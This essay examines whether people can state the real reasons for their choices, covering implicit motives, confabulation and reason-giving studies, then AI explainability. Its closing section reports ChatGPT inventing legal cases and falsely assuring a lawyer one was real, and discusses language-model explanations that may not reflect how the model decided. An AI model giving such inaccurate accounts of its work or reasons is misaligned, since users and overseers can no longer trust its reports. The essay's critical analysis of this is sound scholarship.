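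This explains why people confabulate even when nobody is listening, and why they claim to have had a reason when they could have mentioned an influence. It also explains why people readily admit that they don't know how they remembered a name, since nobody is expected to have reasons for remembering one. It works less well for the students who said they had thought of "Tide" because their mothers used it. They gave a cause, even though a word coming to mind needs no justification. Keeling limits her theory to attitudes such as beliefs and preferences, so these students don't contradict it, but Nisbett and Wilson's theory covers them without any addition. Keeling also acknowledges that nobody has directly tested whether people invent agential reasons more readily for themselves than for others.

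If she is right, the stocking study is poor evidence that people cannot know their agential reasons, because shoppers who chose between identical pairs may not have had any. Her theory would also support de la Puente's argument, because the desire to have had a reason would explain why so few people admit, as Freud's patient with the tablecloth did, that they do not know why they acted.

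## Do people have lasting motives that they cannot report?

The position of a pair of stockings affects a shopper for a few seconds at most. De la Puente was thinking of motives that last longer, such as the shame that still drove Freud's patient to her tablecloth more than ten years after her wedding night. Outside psychoanalysis, the best candidates are implicit motives, which are lasting preferences for certain kinds of goal. Psychologists measure them from the stories people write instead of from what they say about themselves.

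David McClelland and his colleagues, who began this research, concentrated on three such motives. Schultheiss and Köllner (2021), in *Implicit Motives*, describe them as capacities to enjoy mastering difficult tasks (achievement), having close and friendly relationships (affiliation), and having an impact on other people (power). People also report such preferences on questionnaires, and McClelland called these self-attributed motives. The two kinds of motive can differ in the same person. For example, a man may agree on a questionnaire that he loves a challenge, but write several stories in which nobody tries hard at anything.

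### Scoring a story

In the Picture Story Exercise, people look at four to eight pictures, such as a captain talking to a passenger or two women working in a laboratory, and make up a short story about each. A trained coder then looks for passages that express each motive. A character who wins a contest or is upset by failure counts towards achievement, one who is sad about a separation counts towards affiliation, and one who persuades people or gives them help they did not ask for counts towards power. Longer stories tend to contain more of these passages, so researchers adjust for length. *Referential competence is associated with motivational congruence* (Schultheiss, Patalakh and colleagues, 2010) counted passages per 1,000 words, so someone with six achievement passages in 800 words would score 7.5.

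McClelland's group used experiments to decide which themes in a story indicated a motive. They aroused the motive in some people, compared their stories with those of people in a neutral situation, and added the themes that were more common after arousal to the scoring manuals. David Winter studied power by exposing one group to charismatic speeches and another to travel reports. Dan McAdams studied intimacy, which is closely related to affiliation, by comparing stories collected at parties and at fraternity and sorority initiations with stories collected in a classroom.

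These experiments show that a temporary state of mind affects what people write. Someone who writes about power in a neutral situation may have a lasting desire for it, or she may just have finished a political thriller. To tell whether high scores reflect a lasting desire, researchers have to look at what people with those scores do elsewhere.

### What each measure predicts

In 1955, deCharms, McClelland and two colleagues scored people's stories for achievement and found that the scores were unrelated to what those people said about themselves. The story scores predicted how well people remembered things and unscrambled words, while the self-reports predicted how readily they adjusted their ratings of artworks and of other people.

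McClelland, Richard Koestner and Joel Weinberger reviewed 35 years of such research in 1989. According to Illinois State University's *Self-Attributed and Implicit Motives*, they concluded that stories are better at predicting what people do spontaneously over long periods, and questionnaires at predicting their immediate responses in structured situations. Schultheiss and Köllner describe a typical result from the same year, in which Monica Biernat found that students with high story scores for achievement did better at arithmetic, while students who described themselves as achievers were keener to lead a group. Neither measure predicted the other outcome. In a later study, Hagemeyer and colleagues filmed people talking to an experimenter. Story scores for affiliation predicted nonverbal friendliness, such as smiling, and questionnaires predicted how much people said about themselves. However,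 both kinds of motive sometimes influence the same performance.

If it roughly holds, how well a person can explain herself depends on what she is asked to explain. Suppose one of Biernat's students volunteers to lead the group and says she did so because she likes to achieve things. That kind of motive does predict volunteering. The same answer would be a much less convincing explanation of why she did so well at arithmetic. People mostly ask one another to explain choices, and self-attributed motives predict choices fairly well, so her answer can be true even if she also has an implicit motive that she cannot report.

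The two kinds of motive can also work together. Raynor and Entin could predict students' results in a course better when they knew both the students' story scores and how useful the students thought the course was for their careers. McClelland and his co-authors took this to mean that the implicit motive supplies a general push to do things well, which conscious goals direct towards a particular task. A student who says she worked hard for the sake of her career is right, but she leaves out the implicit motive.

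McClelland's group also had a theory about why people find implicit motives hard to describe. According to Thrash and Elliot (2002), in *Implicit and Self-Attributed Achievement Motives*, the theory is that children acquire these motives through emotional experiences before they can talk, and acquire self-attributed motives later, through language. This is close to the delinguistification model and does not require repression. However, there is little evidence for it. In a long-term study, McClelland and David Pilon found that adults had a stronger power motive if, when they were five, their parents had been permissive about aggression and sexual behaviour. Five-year-olds can talk, so this does not show that the motive began without words.

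### Guessing one motive from the other

McClelland, Koestner and Weinberger argued that psychologists should not give the same name to two measures that do not correlate. *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures* (Köllner and Schultheiss, 2014) combines 167 results from 56 samples, with 6,151 people in all. After correcting for sampling and measurement error, it estimates the average correlation between the two kinds of measure at 0.13. The estimates are 0.14 for achievement, 0.12 for affiliation and 0.04 for power, and the estimate for power is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

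A correlation of 0.13 is of almost no use for guessing. Suppose you know only that a woman's self-attributed achievement motive is stronger than most people's, and you want to know whether her implicit motive is too. If both motives follow a bell-shaped distribution and have a correlation of *r*, the probability is

*p* = ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π.

With *r* at 0.13, *p* is about 0.54, so you would guess correctly for about 54 women in 100, compared with 50 if you tossed a coin. For power, you would guess correctly for about 51. Even if a woman rated herself above 84 per cent of people, your best guess would put her implicit motive above only about 55 per cent.

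The correlation was also smaller in later studies, and by about 2000 it could no longer be distinguished from zero. Köllner and Schultheiss suspect that early researchers hoped to replace the laborious stories with questionnaires, and mostly published studies in which the two agreed. If so, 0.13 is too high. But later researchers had learned to expect no correlation, which may have influenced what they published too.

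The two measures might disagree because they cover different things. A questionnaire may ask whether someone enjoys difficult work in general, whereas people write each story about one particular scene. Schultheiss and colleagues therefore wrote a questionnaire about the pictures, with items that matched the categories used to score the stories. For instance, it asked whether people would try to persuade the other person in that situation. Participants' answers still did not reliably agree with their stories.

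Some people's self-reported motives match their implicit motives more closely than others' do. Thrash and Elliot found a correlation of 0.22 between the two for achievement among 167 students, and the match was closer in students who were more self-determined, meaning that they were guided more by their own needs than by impulse or social pressure. Perhaps the less self-determined students had adopted ambitions that people around them admired. If so, they would describe their motives wrongly because they had mistaken those ambitions for their own, and a larger vocabulary would not help them.

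### From experience to words

Schultheiss and colleagues have a different explanation for why some people's motives match better. They call the ability to turn nonverbal experience into words quickly "referential competence", and measure it with a simple task. People read colour words aloud from a screen and name the colours of square patches. Naming takes longer because they have to find the word, and the score is

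(naming time − reading time) / (naming time + reading time).

In the first of four studies, students took an average of 502 milliseconds to read a word and 632 to name a patch, which gives a score of about 0.11. Lower scores mean greater competence. The scores were stable, with a correlation of 0.80 between two sessions two weeks apart.

In the next two studies, 94 American and 99 German students wrote picture stories, listed a personal goal for each of the three motives, and rated how committed they were to it. Those who named colours faster tended to be more committed to the goals that suited their implicit motives. The average correlation across these studies and the fourth was 0.275. By the formula above, about 59 of 100 people with above-average referential competence would also have an above-average match.

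However, quick namers were not clearly better at describing themselves. When Schultheiss and colleagues compared the stories with questionnaires about people's values, the relationship was weak in the American study and absent in the German one. A quick namer may choose suitable goals because she notices which ones appeal to her, but still be unable to say what they have in common, much like MacIntyre's inarticulate shy man.

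The fourth study tested whether imagining goals could also help people choose ones that suit their motives. Students rated goals they might pursue in a voluntary organisation, such as sorting out its finances or spending time with old people who had no family. Some first imagined pursuing each goal and focused on how this felt. Among the others, quick namers again preferred goals that suited their motives, but naming speed made no reliable difference among those who had imagined the goals. Schultheiss and colleagues infer that imagining a goal helps everyone to consult their implicit motives. But the students who imagined the goals did not choose reliably better matches than the others on average, so the evidence that imagination helps is incomplete.

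If people misjudge their motives because they cannot put feelings into words, the mismatch should be especially large in people with alexithymia, who have difficulty identifying and describing their feelings. The American students also filled in an alexithymia questionnaire, which asked, for example, whether they struggled to find the right words for their feelings. Their answers were almost unrelated to naming speed or to how well their goals and values matched their implicit motives.

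This is only weak evidence against the idea, because the questionnaire relies on people to report their own difficulty with introspection, and someone who is badly out of touch with her feelings may not know it. The participants were also students, few of whom may have had severe difficulties.

Even if a test could measure alexithymia perfectly, the condition would fit de la Puente's thesis only partly. A woman who knows that she cannot find words for her feelings can truthfully tell a friend that she isn't sure why she snapped at a colleague. Someone who finds words easily is more likely to give a false explanation, as P.S. did about the shovel.

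### How far to trust the stories

All of this assumes that the stories measure a motive. Schultheiss and Köllner report that trained coders agree well, with correlations typically above 0.75, but that the writers are less consistent. When people write a second set of stories, their scores correlate with their first scores at 0.71 after a day, 0.60 after a week, 0.52 after a month and 0.37 after a year. Scores for different pictures in the same session agree even less.

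Unstable scores correlate weakly with everything. Köllner and Schultheiss corrected for measurement error, but for the stories they mainly had figures on how well coders agreed, which averaged 0.86 and say nothing about changes in the writer. The correction divides a correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If one uses the one-year figure of 0.37 for the stories and their average of 0.75 for the questionnaires, the uncorrected correlation of 0.095 becomes

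0.095 / √(0.37 × 0.75) ≈ 0.18.

That would let you guess right about 56 people in 100 instead of 54, so instability does not explain away the mismatch.

The inconsistency between pictures is a more serious problem for the claim that the motives last. John Atkinson and David Birch argued that a motive subsides once a person has expressed it, so someone who has just written about power is less likely to do so for the next picture. Tests of this idea have had mixed results. Schultheiss and two colleagues propose instead that each person's motives respond to particular situations. For example, a woman might write about power when she sees a picture of a captain but not when she sees one of a laboratory. They found that such patterns were moderately stable over two weeks, and Busch and Hofer found the same over 18 months. This defence is reasonable, but it makes an implicit motive look more like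 a collection of reactions to different scenes than one general desire.

Other implicit tests do not settle the question. *Investigating Measures of Achievement Motivation(s)* compared three questionnaires and three implicit tests in 150 people. The questionnaires seemed to measure a single thing, but the implicit tests did not. The implicit tests also no longer predicted other outcomes once the researchers took intelligence into account. Schultheiss and Köllner reject two well-known alternatives to the Picture Story Exercise because nobody has validated them by first arousing a motive. They may be right, but much of the case for implicit motives then rests on one method. If a person's stories and questionnaire answers disagree, one cannot assume that the stories reveal what that person really wants.

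### Predicting one's own attitudes

A low correlation also leaves open whether people could report the motive if asked in the right way. Researchers have tested this more directly with implicit attitudes, which are automatic likes and dislikes. They usually measure these with the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words and pictures on a computer. If someone sorts faster when one social group shares a key with pleasant words, researchers infer that she automatically reacts more favourably to that group. People's results often differ from what they say about the group, and many psychologists concluded that people were unaware of these attitudes.

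In 2014, Adam Hahn and colleagues asked people to predict their results on five such tests before taking them, and their predictions were surprisingly accurate. *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited*, by Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn, combined 17 repetitions of the experiment and found an average corrected correlation of 0.56 between each person's predictions and results. The average was 0.61 in the laboratory and 0.37 online. *Further Evidence That People Are Aware of Their Implicit Attitudes*, by Andreychik, Conlon and colleagues (2023), found that people could also predict their results on two other implicit measures.

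These correlations show that people knew roughly which groups they would react to more favourably, but knew less about how strong their reactions were. Goedderz (2023) notes that the same participants systematically underestimated and mislabelled their results, and that people are often surprised when they see them. For example, a man may correctly expect a stronger reaction to one group than to another, yet describe his preference as slight when the test classifies it as strong.

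He may also be making an inference from what he knows about how his society regards these groups and how he has behaved towards them, much as Nisbett and Wilson thought people did when they explained their choices. Goedderz and colleagues found that people predicted better than they could have from knowing the usual pattern alone, but he could still be inferring from his own past behaviour.

*Awareness of implicit attitudes reexamined* describes experiments that avoid this problem by giving people new attitudes in the laboratory. The association between people's predictions and their results was 0.38 when their implicit attitudes agreed with what they openly said, and 0.11 when the two diverged. This is a difficulty for Hahn's view, because divergent cases are the ones where people would need special access to their implicit attitudes. But the participants had only just acquired their attitudes,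 so they had had far less chance to notice their own reactions than someone who has enjoyed winning arguments for thirty years.

### Unverbalisable or unverbalised

An implicit test does not require a person to be aware of what it measures, but she may be aware of it anyway, just as a thermometer can detect a fever that the patient already feels. Gawronski (2019) observes that claims about unawareness often rest on little more than the fact that these tests do not require awareness.

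McClelland's group thought people could discover their implicit motives through rigorous self-examination, as Thrash and Elliot point out. Schultheiss and Köllner make the stronger claim that people in general have no conscious access to how strong these motives are. The low correlations are compatible with both views. They show that people seldom describe themselves as their stories would suggest, but not how those people would describe themselves after a month of paying attention to what they enjoy.

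Hahn and Goedderz, in *Trait-unconsciousness, State-unconsciousness, Preconsciousness, and Social Miscalibration in the Context of Implicit Evaluations*, distinguish what a person can never become aware of from what she is unaware of at a particular time. They reject the first as a description of implicit attitudes but think some evidence supports the second. An implicit motive could likewise be temporarily impossible to put into words. A woman who has never noticed how much she enjoys influencing people may be unable to say so when a friend asks why she stood for the parish council, but able to a year later.

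To test this for motives, researchers could ask people to predict which themes would dominate their stories, then ask again after they had observed themselves for a few weeks. A correct prediction would still not be an avowal, because the woman might have worked it out from her career.

On present evidence, it is safer to say that people do not put their implicit motives into words than that they cannot. Gawronski and Corneille (2024), in *Unawareness of attitudes, their environmental causes, and their behavioral effects*, similarly find surprisingly little strong evidence that people are unaware of their attitudes. This undercuts the claim of necessity in de la Puente's thesis, but it is less reassuring for the woman's friend. If the woman has not noticed that she loves influence, she will leave it out of her explanation whether or not she could have noticed.

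## Does putting a motive into words change it?

Suppose the woman who stood for the parish council tells her friend that she did it to save the village bus. She actually wanted influence, and had hardly thought about the bus until her friend asked. Having said it, she may join the transport committee because that fits her answer, and find the work dull. But she may also start to care about the bus, partly because people expect her to, and a year later it may be her main reason for going to meetings. Psychologists have mostly studied how giving reasons can lead people astray, while several philosophers have been more interested in how people live up to the reasons they give.

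### Choosing by what is easy to say

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 students' ratings of strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Before rating the jams, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, and the others wrote about why they had chosen their main subject at university. The ratings of students who wrote about their subject agreed fairly well with the experts' ratings, with a correlation of 0.55, but the correlation was only 0.11 for those who analysed their reasons for liking or disliking the jams. Newell and Shanks discuss these results in the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*. In a second study, of 243 students choosing courses, those who analysed their reasons also moved further from expert opinion.

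Agreement with experts is an odd test of taste, since nobody is wrong to enjoy a jam that experts dislike. *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993) therefore tested whether people who analysed their reasons were happy with what they chose. The researchers showed 43 women five posters, two of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh and three humorous ones, such as a photograph of a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". About half of the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others wrote about their studies and career plans. Each woman then rated the posters and, with nobody watching, picked one to keep as an unexpected gift.

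Of the 21 women who had not analysed their reasons, 20 chose a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who had. About 25 days later, an experimenter telephoned the women and asked questions such as whether the poster was on the wall and how much money they would want for it. Those who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied, with an average score of −0.26 on a standardised scale, against 0.26 for the others.

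The women who gave reasons listed an average of 1.95 for liking each humorous poster and 0.92 for disliking it, compared with 1.59 and 1.20 for each painting. Yet the women who had not looked for reasons overwhelmingly preferred the paintings. Wilson and colleagues infer that it was easy to say what was good about the humorous posters but hard to say what was appealing about the paintings. The women who gave reasons then adopted the attitude those reasons implied. The correlation between how favourable a woman's reasons were and how much she said she liked each poster was 0.93.

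A woman who took the cat poster home "because it's funny" may well have explained her choice correctly. Giving reasons had made the joke matter more to her than it normally would. Over the next few weeks she presumably stopped thinking about her reasons, and her usual taste returned. If this is right, asking people for reasons before they choose can make their explanations more accurate but their choices worse.

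The evidence that the regret came from choosing the wrong kind of poster is thin. If it did, women who analysed their reasons and still chose a painting should have been as happy as women who chose a painting without analysing their reasons, but they scored −0.10 compared with 0.23. Only six women who analysed their reasons and chose a humorous poster answered the follow-up questions, too few for a useful comparison.

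Newell and Shanks raise two objections to the jam study that the poster study partly answers. First, most of the students tasted all five jams before giving any reasons, so they may have forgotten some of the flavours. Five students who gave their reasons straight after tasting each jam agreed more with the experts, though five is too few to be conclusive. The women in the poster study had the posters in front of them as they wrote their reasons, so they didn't have to rely on memory. Second, the students may have matched their ratings to their reasons to look consistent. In the poster study, the experimenter threw the written reasons away before the women rated anything, and the ratings were anonymous.

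Analysing reasons does not always have this effect. Wilson and colleagues doubt that it would change anyone's opinion of a can opener, because there are few plausible reasons for liking one and those reasons are probably the real ones. Women who had taken more art courses also seemed less affected, perhaps because their reasons were more consistent with one another.

Paying attention to a feeling without trying to explain it may be safer. Wilson and Dunn describe experiments in which Schultheiss and Joachim Brunstein asked people to imagine in detail how they would feel in a situation such as a competitive video game. Afterwards, their stated motives closely matched their implicit ones, whereas the two were unrelated in people who had not done the exercise. The woman on the parish council might therefore learn more about her motives by imagining how she would feel at a committee meeting than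 by listing her reasons for going to one.

### Describing a face

Putting a memory into words can also interfere with it. In 1990, Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Those who then described the robber's face were 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up than those who did an unrelated task. The researchers called this verbal overshadowing.

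Other researchers had trouble repeating the result, so in 2014 Alogna and colleagues reran the experiment in a large number of laboratories. According to *Registered Replication Report* (2014), people who described the robber immediately after the video were 4 percentage points less likely to identify him than people who had not described him. When they waited 20 minutes before describing him, the difference was 16 points. In *Turning the Lens* (2014), Schooler explains that the first round, with the immediate description, used the wrong timing by mistake. He had checked the plan without noticing that people in his first experiment described the face after a delay, just before they saw the line-up.

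The effect is therefore real, but it may not come from damage to memory. In the replications, people who had described the robber were more likely to say that he was not in the line-up, but no more likely to pick the wrong man. Holdstock, Dalton and colleagues (2022), in *Lineup identification in young and older witnesses*, tested 2,000 people and showed half of them a line-up without the culprit, so they could measure separately how well people told guilty faces from innocent ones and how willing they were to choose anyone. Describing the culprit made people more cautious, but did not detectably make them worse at telling the faces apart. An earlier experiment with the same procedure found that it did make them worse, so the question is still open.

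These results are weak evidence about motives. A witness has seen a particular face, and the police can check whether she picks the right man, but someone describing her own motive may have no such clear impression to start with. If describing a face mainly makes people cautious, describing a motive seems to have a different effect, because the women in the poster study chose readily once they had found their reasons.

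### Thinking aloud and explaining

A researcher who wants to know how people choose needs a way of asking that doesn't change the choice. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that thinking aloud can do this, because people only voice what they are already attending to. Someone multiplying 27 by 14 in her head might say "four sevens are twenty-eight, carry the two", which she would have had in mind anyway. If a researcher interrupts to ask why she began with the units, she has to search for something that was not in her mind, such as how her teacher taught her. The search takes her attention from the sum and may lead her to another method. In *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, Ericsson and Simon (1998) likewise contrast thinking aloud with describing and explaining one's thoughts.

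Later evidence mostly supports them. Across 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants, thinking aloud had no detectable effect on how well people performed, while explaining improved their performance. This improvement does not necessarily conflict with the jam and poster studies, because the tasks differ. Someone who has to justify each step of a calculation may catch a mistake, because good reasons lead to the right answer. When she has to justify liking a Monet, reasons that seem good are not guaranteed to lead to the right choice.

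The timing of the question also matters. If a friend asks a woman to explain a choice she is still making, her answer can change it. If he asks afterwards, she has to rely on memory and may fill the gaps with guesses. Her answer can no longer change that choice, but it can change her attitude and so affect what she chooses next time.

Thinking aloud avoids many of these problems, but it helps little with unconscious motives, because people can voice only what they are attending to. Freud's young patient carried the clocks out of her bedroom every night. She could have thought aloud while doing so and never mentioned that she was afraid to sleep.

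### Living up to a reason

The philosopher Victoria McGeer is more hopeful. She thinks that when people talk about their own minds, they are often committing themselves as well as describing themselves. If a man tells his friends that he prefers walking to driving, they can hold him to it, much as they could hold him to a promise. If he then takes the car everywhere, they will tease him or stop believing him, so he has a motive to walk more. On this view, people know their own minds partly because they can make their behaviour fit what they have said. Leon de Bruin and Derek Strijbos apply the idea to confabulation, arguing that someone who gives the wrong reason for a choice may still make their later behaviour match it by acting on that reason.

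Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, uses this view to argue that human decisions can be easier to understand than those of AI systems, whose explanations do not regulate what they do next. The evidence comes from studies of choice blindness. When people who had justified a swapped photograph later saw the same pair of faces again, they chose the face they had given reasons for. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues asked people to rate a political statement, then falsely told some of them that they had favoured the opposite view. Many did not notice and defended that view. Their attitudes were still changed a week later, especially if they had given reasons.

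These experiments show that people stand by a choice or an opinion they have defended, but they show less about whether people stand by the particular reason they gave. If a man says he chose a woman's photograph for her earrings, the view predicts that he will pay more attention to earrings in other photographs. If he only keeps choosing the same photograph, he may have grown attached to it without caring about earrings.

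Peters's evidence about reasons comes mainly from ordinary social life. If a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience and then hires someone equally inexperienced, people will call her inconsistent. Peters argues that such complaints are fairly rare, and that they would be common if people were usually wrong about why they decide things. But a rejected applicant seldom sees the other applications, so the recruiter could be inconsistent for years before anyone complained. It is also easy to act consistently with a vague reason. Frank, whose bias against women led him to hire Arno for his typing, could go on saying he hires the best typist as long as he keeps overrating how fast men type.

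The poster study seems to point the other way, since the women apparently returned to their old tastes within weeks. But the experimenter had told them they would not have to hand in their reasons, so nobody could hold them to what they had written. Strandberg's participants were defending political opinions, which people may feel more obliged to keep. A better test would use the same posters and randomly assign people either to write their reasons privately or to give them to a friend who will visit their room.

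### Discovering a motive and making up one's mind

Charles Taylor thinks words can change a feeling more directly, without anyone else's expectations. In his view, what a person feels depends partly on how she understands it. A man who is uneasy around a successful friend may at first call this dislike. If he comes to see it as envy, he may feel ashamed of it, and the friend's faults may seem less important. Taylor also thinks a person can describe a feeling wrongly and distort it.

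Putting a feeling into words can make it more definite, which makes some explanations hard to check. If a man says "I avoided my friend because I envied him", he is using a word that fits how he feels now to explain what he did when his feelings were less definite. He could still look for evidence. If he avoided his friend mainly after the friend's promotions, envy is a better explanation than dislike.

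Richard Moran distinguishes discovering an attitude from making up one's mind. A woman who wonders whether she resents her brother might look for evidence, such as how curtly she speaks to him, or she might ask whether he has done anything to deserve resentment. If she decides that he has not, and stops resenting him, she has made up her mind. Moran thinks that people's special authority about their own attitudes depends on being able to settle them this way. Max, by contrast, relied on evidence when his therapist persuaded him that he was angry with his mother.

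But people can make up their minds only about what is not yet settled. The woman can decide whether to go on resenting her brother, but she needs evidence to tell whether resentment made her miss his wedding last year. The women with the posters seem to have been making up their minds about the posters when they thought they were reporting a taste they already had.

### Was the first answer right?

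Peters accepts that people cannot change the causes of a past decision by later living up to their explanation of it. The rejected applicant wants to know why she did not get the job. If the recruiter rejected her for her accent, told her the reason was her lack of experience, and only then became strict about experience, that explanation was false, though it may be true of the next rejection.

The recruiter's later strictness doesn't show that her first explanation was right. If she had blamed spelling mistakes instead, she might have become just as strict about spelling. Since giving either explanation could make it true afterwards, her later behaviour is no evidence that she gave the right one. Choice-blindness studies are the clearest example, because people's later choices match a report of their original choice that the experimenters know is false.

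Self-regulation also makes later behaviour weaker evidence of the original motive. Suppose a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience, and a listener thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that this was her reason. If it was, she has a 95 per cent chance of rejecting the next inexperienced applicant. If it was not, and she makes no effort to act consistently with her answer, the chance is 30 per cent. A second rejection should then raise the listener's confidence in her answer from 50 to 76 per cent. But if she would try to be consistent either way, and this raises the 30 per cent chance to 80, the same rejection should raise the listener's confidence only to 54 per cent.

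The timing of the report therefore matters. Morris, Carlson and colleagues waited until people had made all their choices before asking what had mattered to them, so people could not have made their reports accurate by adjusting their choices to fit.

Wilson and Dunn distinguish self-revelation, in which people infer from their behaviour a state they already had, from self-fabrication, in which they infer one they did not have. For example, a man eating his fourth helping of clam dip may conclude that he loves it, when he is really eating it to please his grandmother, who keeps offering it. If he then orders clam dip at every party, he may come to love it, but he still ate the fourth helping to please her. Most experiments have shown self-fabrication, but this is partly because it is much easier to arrange.

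But reasons can shape behaviour in advance. Peters describes how doctors learn the reasons for a practice during training and follow it until it becomes automatic. A doctor may later be sure of a decision but have forgotten the reason for it, much like Burwood's listener who recognises Scarlatti. If a colleague reminds her of the reason she learned and she gives it as her own, she may well be right about why she made the decision, because that reason formed the habit behind it.

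The woman on the parish council has no such history with the bus. Her friend will not learn much about why she stood by watching how hard she campaigns for it now. He would learn more from what she did before he asked her. If she had already run for the school governors and the tennis club committee, neither of which has anything to do with buses, he has some reason to think she likes influence.

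## Does an AI system have reasons that it could state?

The friend of the woman on the parish council can assume that she stood because of something she wanted, but someone who asks a machine for its reasons cannot make the same assumption about the machine. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) describes an imaginary personnel manager, Herbert, whose company uses software to rank job applicants. Herbert thinks that April, a Black woman, should stay in the running, but the software leaves her out of the top three, and he wants to know why.

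He may be asking for facts that count against hiring April, such as a lack of experience, so that he can judge whether the ranking is good. He may be asking what in her file lowered her rank, which could be her postcode. Or he may want the software's own reason, as he might want a colleague's. Software can help him with facts and causes whether or not it has a point of view. Philosophers disagree about whether it can have a reason of its own.

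Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that it is difficult, if not impossible, for people to get what they want from such explanations when they come from an automated system. In a passage that Downes (2025) quotes, Taylor writes that anyone who asks for reasons treats the source of the decision as a rational being like herself, and compares asking an automated system for reasons to asking a cloud why it rained. The comparison is a little unfair, because people designed the software and a company chose to use it, so April at least has somebody to ask.

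### Reasons without awareness

Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, thinks people can judge a machine's decision without settling whether the machine has a mind. He relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means treating something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires to predict what it will do. This works well for a chess computer. If you suppose that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are, you can narrow twenty or thirty possible moves to about four without calculating how electrons flow through its circuits.

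Zerilli applies the idea to a neural network that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. Suppose it has learned, among other things, to class people over 21 as high risk if their offence scores above 8 on a ten-point scale, and to class people who have behaved well in prison as low risk. You can then predict that it will class a well-behaved 18-year-old whose first offence scores 7 as low risk. These rules explain the network's prediction as a parole officer's beliefs would explain her decision. A prisoner who learns that the network associates Hispanic ancestry with crime can also contest his score without knowing anything else about how the network works.

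Zerilli also argues from fairness. When a council bans tall buildings, people accept the explanation that the councillors want to protect the area's recreational facilities and believe the ban will do so. Nobody demands scans of the councillors' brains. Since brains are at least as hard to follow as neural networks, Zerilli sees no reason to demand more of a machine that does a person's job. He is writing about programs that learn to classify cases from labelled examples. He considers these too simple to deceive anyone, but that is a much less safe assumption about a language model.

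Baum and colleagues reach a similar view by asking what Herbert needs. If he agrees with the software, it adds nothing to his decision. If he disagrees and cannot see why it ranked April low, he often has no good way to choose between its ranking and his own judgement. He needs to compare its reasons with his. The difference may be over a fact, such as how long April has worked, or over how much that fact should count.

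Baum and colleagues loosen the usual definition of a motivating reason to allow for such reasons. They define it functionally, as information that plays a certain role in producing the output, whether or not the system is aware of it. They accept that this information may be hard to find but think a simpler model can approximate it. Their example is LIME, a program that tests how another program responds to inputs similar to the one in question and fits a simple model to those responses. LIME might show that an image classifier labelled a photograph "wolf" because there was snow in it.

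The functional definition makes it easy, perhaps too easy, for a machine to have reasons. The voter discussed earlier found a candidate honest largely because the candidate dressed neatly. Information about the clothes helped to produce her vote, so it seems to count as her motivating reason under this definition, although she never thought the clothes counted in anyone's favour. The usual definition exists partly to exclude such cases. Herbert would want to know that snow had produced the label "wolf", but he would learn just as much if LIME's designers called the snow a cause rather than a reason.

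### Reasons or causes?

Graff's *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) makes a similar complaint about Zerilli and about Baum and colleagues. On some theories, a reason explains an action because it causes or disposes the person to act. But having a reason also means taking something to count in favour of acting, and it is unclear what in a neural network's calculations could amount to that.

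On other theories, giving someone's reason means showing what seemed good about the action from her point of view, and whoever does this must be able to answer further questions. If a recruiter says she rejected April for lack of experience, Herbert can ask why experience matters so much for this job. LIME's list of the features that lowered April's score does not answer that question. Graff concludes that such lists are better understood as causal explanations, and that people may rely on them too heavily if they mistake them for reasons.

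This seems right about LIME. Graff's argument does not directly address language models, and it is less decisive against them because a language model will readily give Herbert an explanation of why experience matters. But that explanation may have nothing to do with how the model ranked April.

Peters raises a different objection to Zerilli's view that an explanation is good enough if it is easy to understand and predicts what the system will do. If age and ethnicity are correlated in the prison records, an explanation program may report that the network classed a man as high risk because of his age, when the network actually used his ethnicity. The explanation will still predict the network's classifications fairly well.

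For example, suppose that 50 of 100 prisoners belong to a minority, and the network classes those 50, and only those, as high risk. Forty-five of them are under 25, compared with five of the other prisoners. The explanation "high risk because under 25" then fits 90 of the 100 results. It fails only for the five older members of the minority and the five young prisoners outside it, the ten people whose scores could reveal the bias.

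An investigator could expose the mistake by resubmitting a prisoner's file with a different age, and then with a different ethnicity. Zerilli could welcome this test, because he wants an explanation to cite factors that would let someone predict the same outcome if events were replayed. But an explanation that passes the test is a good causal explanation, and Graff never denied that a machine's behaviour can have a good causal explanation.

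For Peters, the example also shows how people differ from AI explanation systems. A parole officer who said she based her decisions on age might try to do so from then on, since people often try to act on the reasons they give. LIME's report has no effect on the network it describes, and engineers would have little reason to change that. If the network had to follow the simple rules in the explanation, it would lose any accuracy gained from its complexity, and engineers could use the rules without it.

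### When a language model explains itself

LIME is separate from the program it explains, whereas a language model writes explanations of its own answers. Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that this does not make its explanations any better grounded. Suppose Herbert gives a language model the applicants' files, it ranks April last, and he asks why. The explanation comes from another run of the model. Sarkar concludes that if this run has no access to information about the calculations that put April last, the explanation cannot reflect them.

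Asking for the ranking and the explanation together does not help. The request for an explanation may change the ranking, perhaps for the better, but the model still produces the explanation as more text. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they stand outside the output they appear to explain.

He worries that people will trust them anyway. In 2023, New York lawyers submitted a legal brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had tried to check a case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT replied that it was and could be found in the standard legal databases.

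Much of Sarkar's argument depends on the word "if". The model may still have access to traces of the earlier calculation when it explains the ranking, and only experiments can show whether it uses them. Even without that access, it could infer the right explanation as a bystander could, from April's file and what it has learned about how recruiters usually judge people. So "cannot" is too strong here, for much the same reason that "necessarily" was too strong in de la Puente's thesis.

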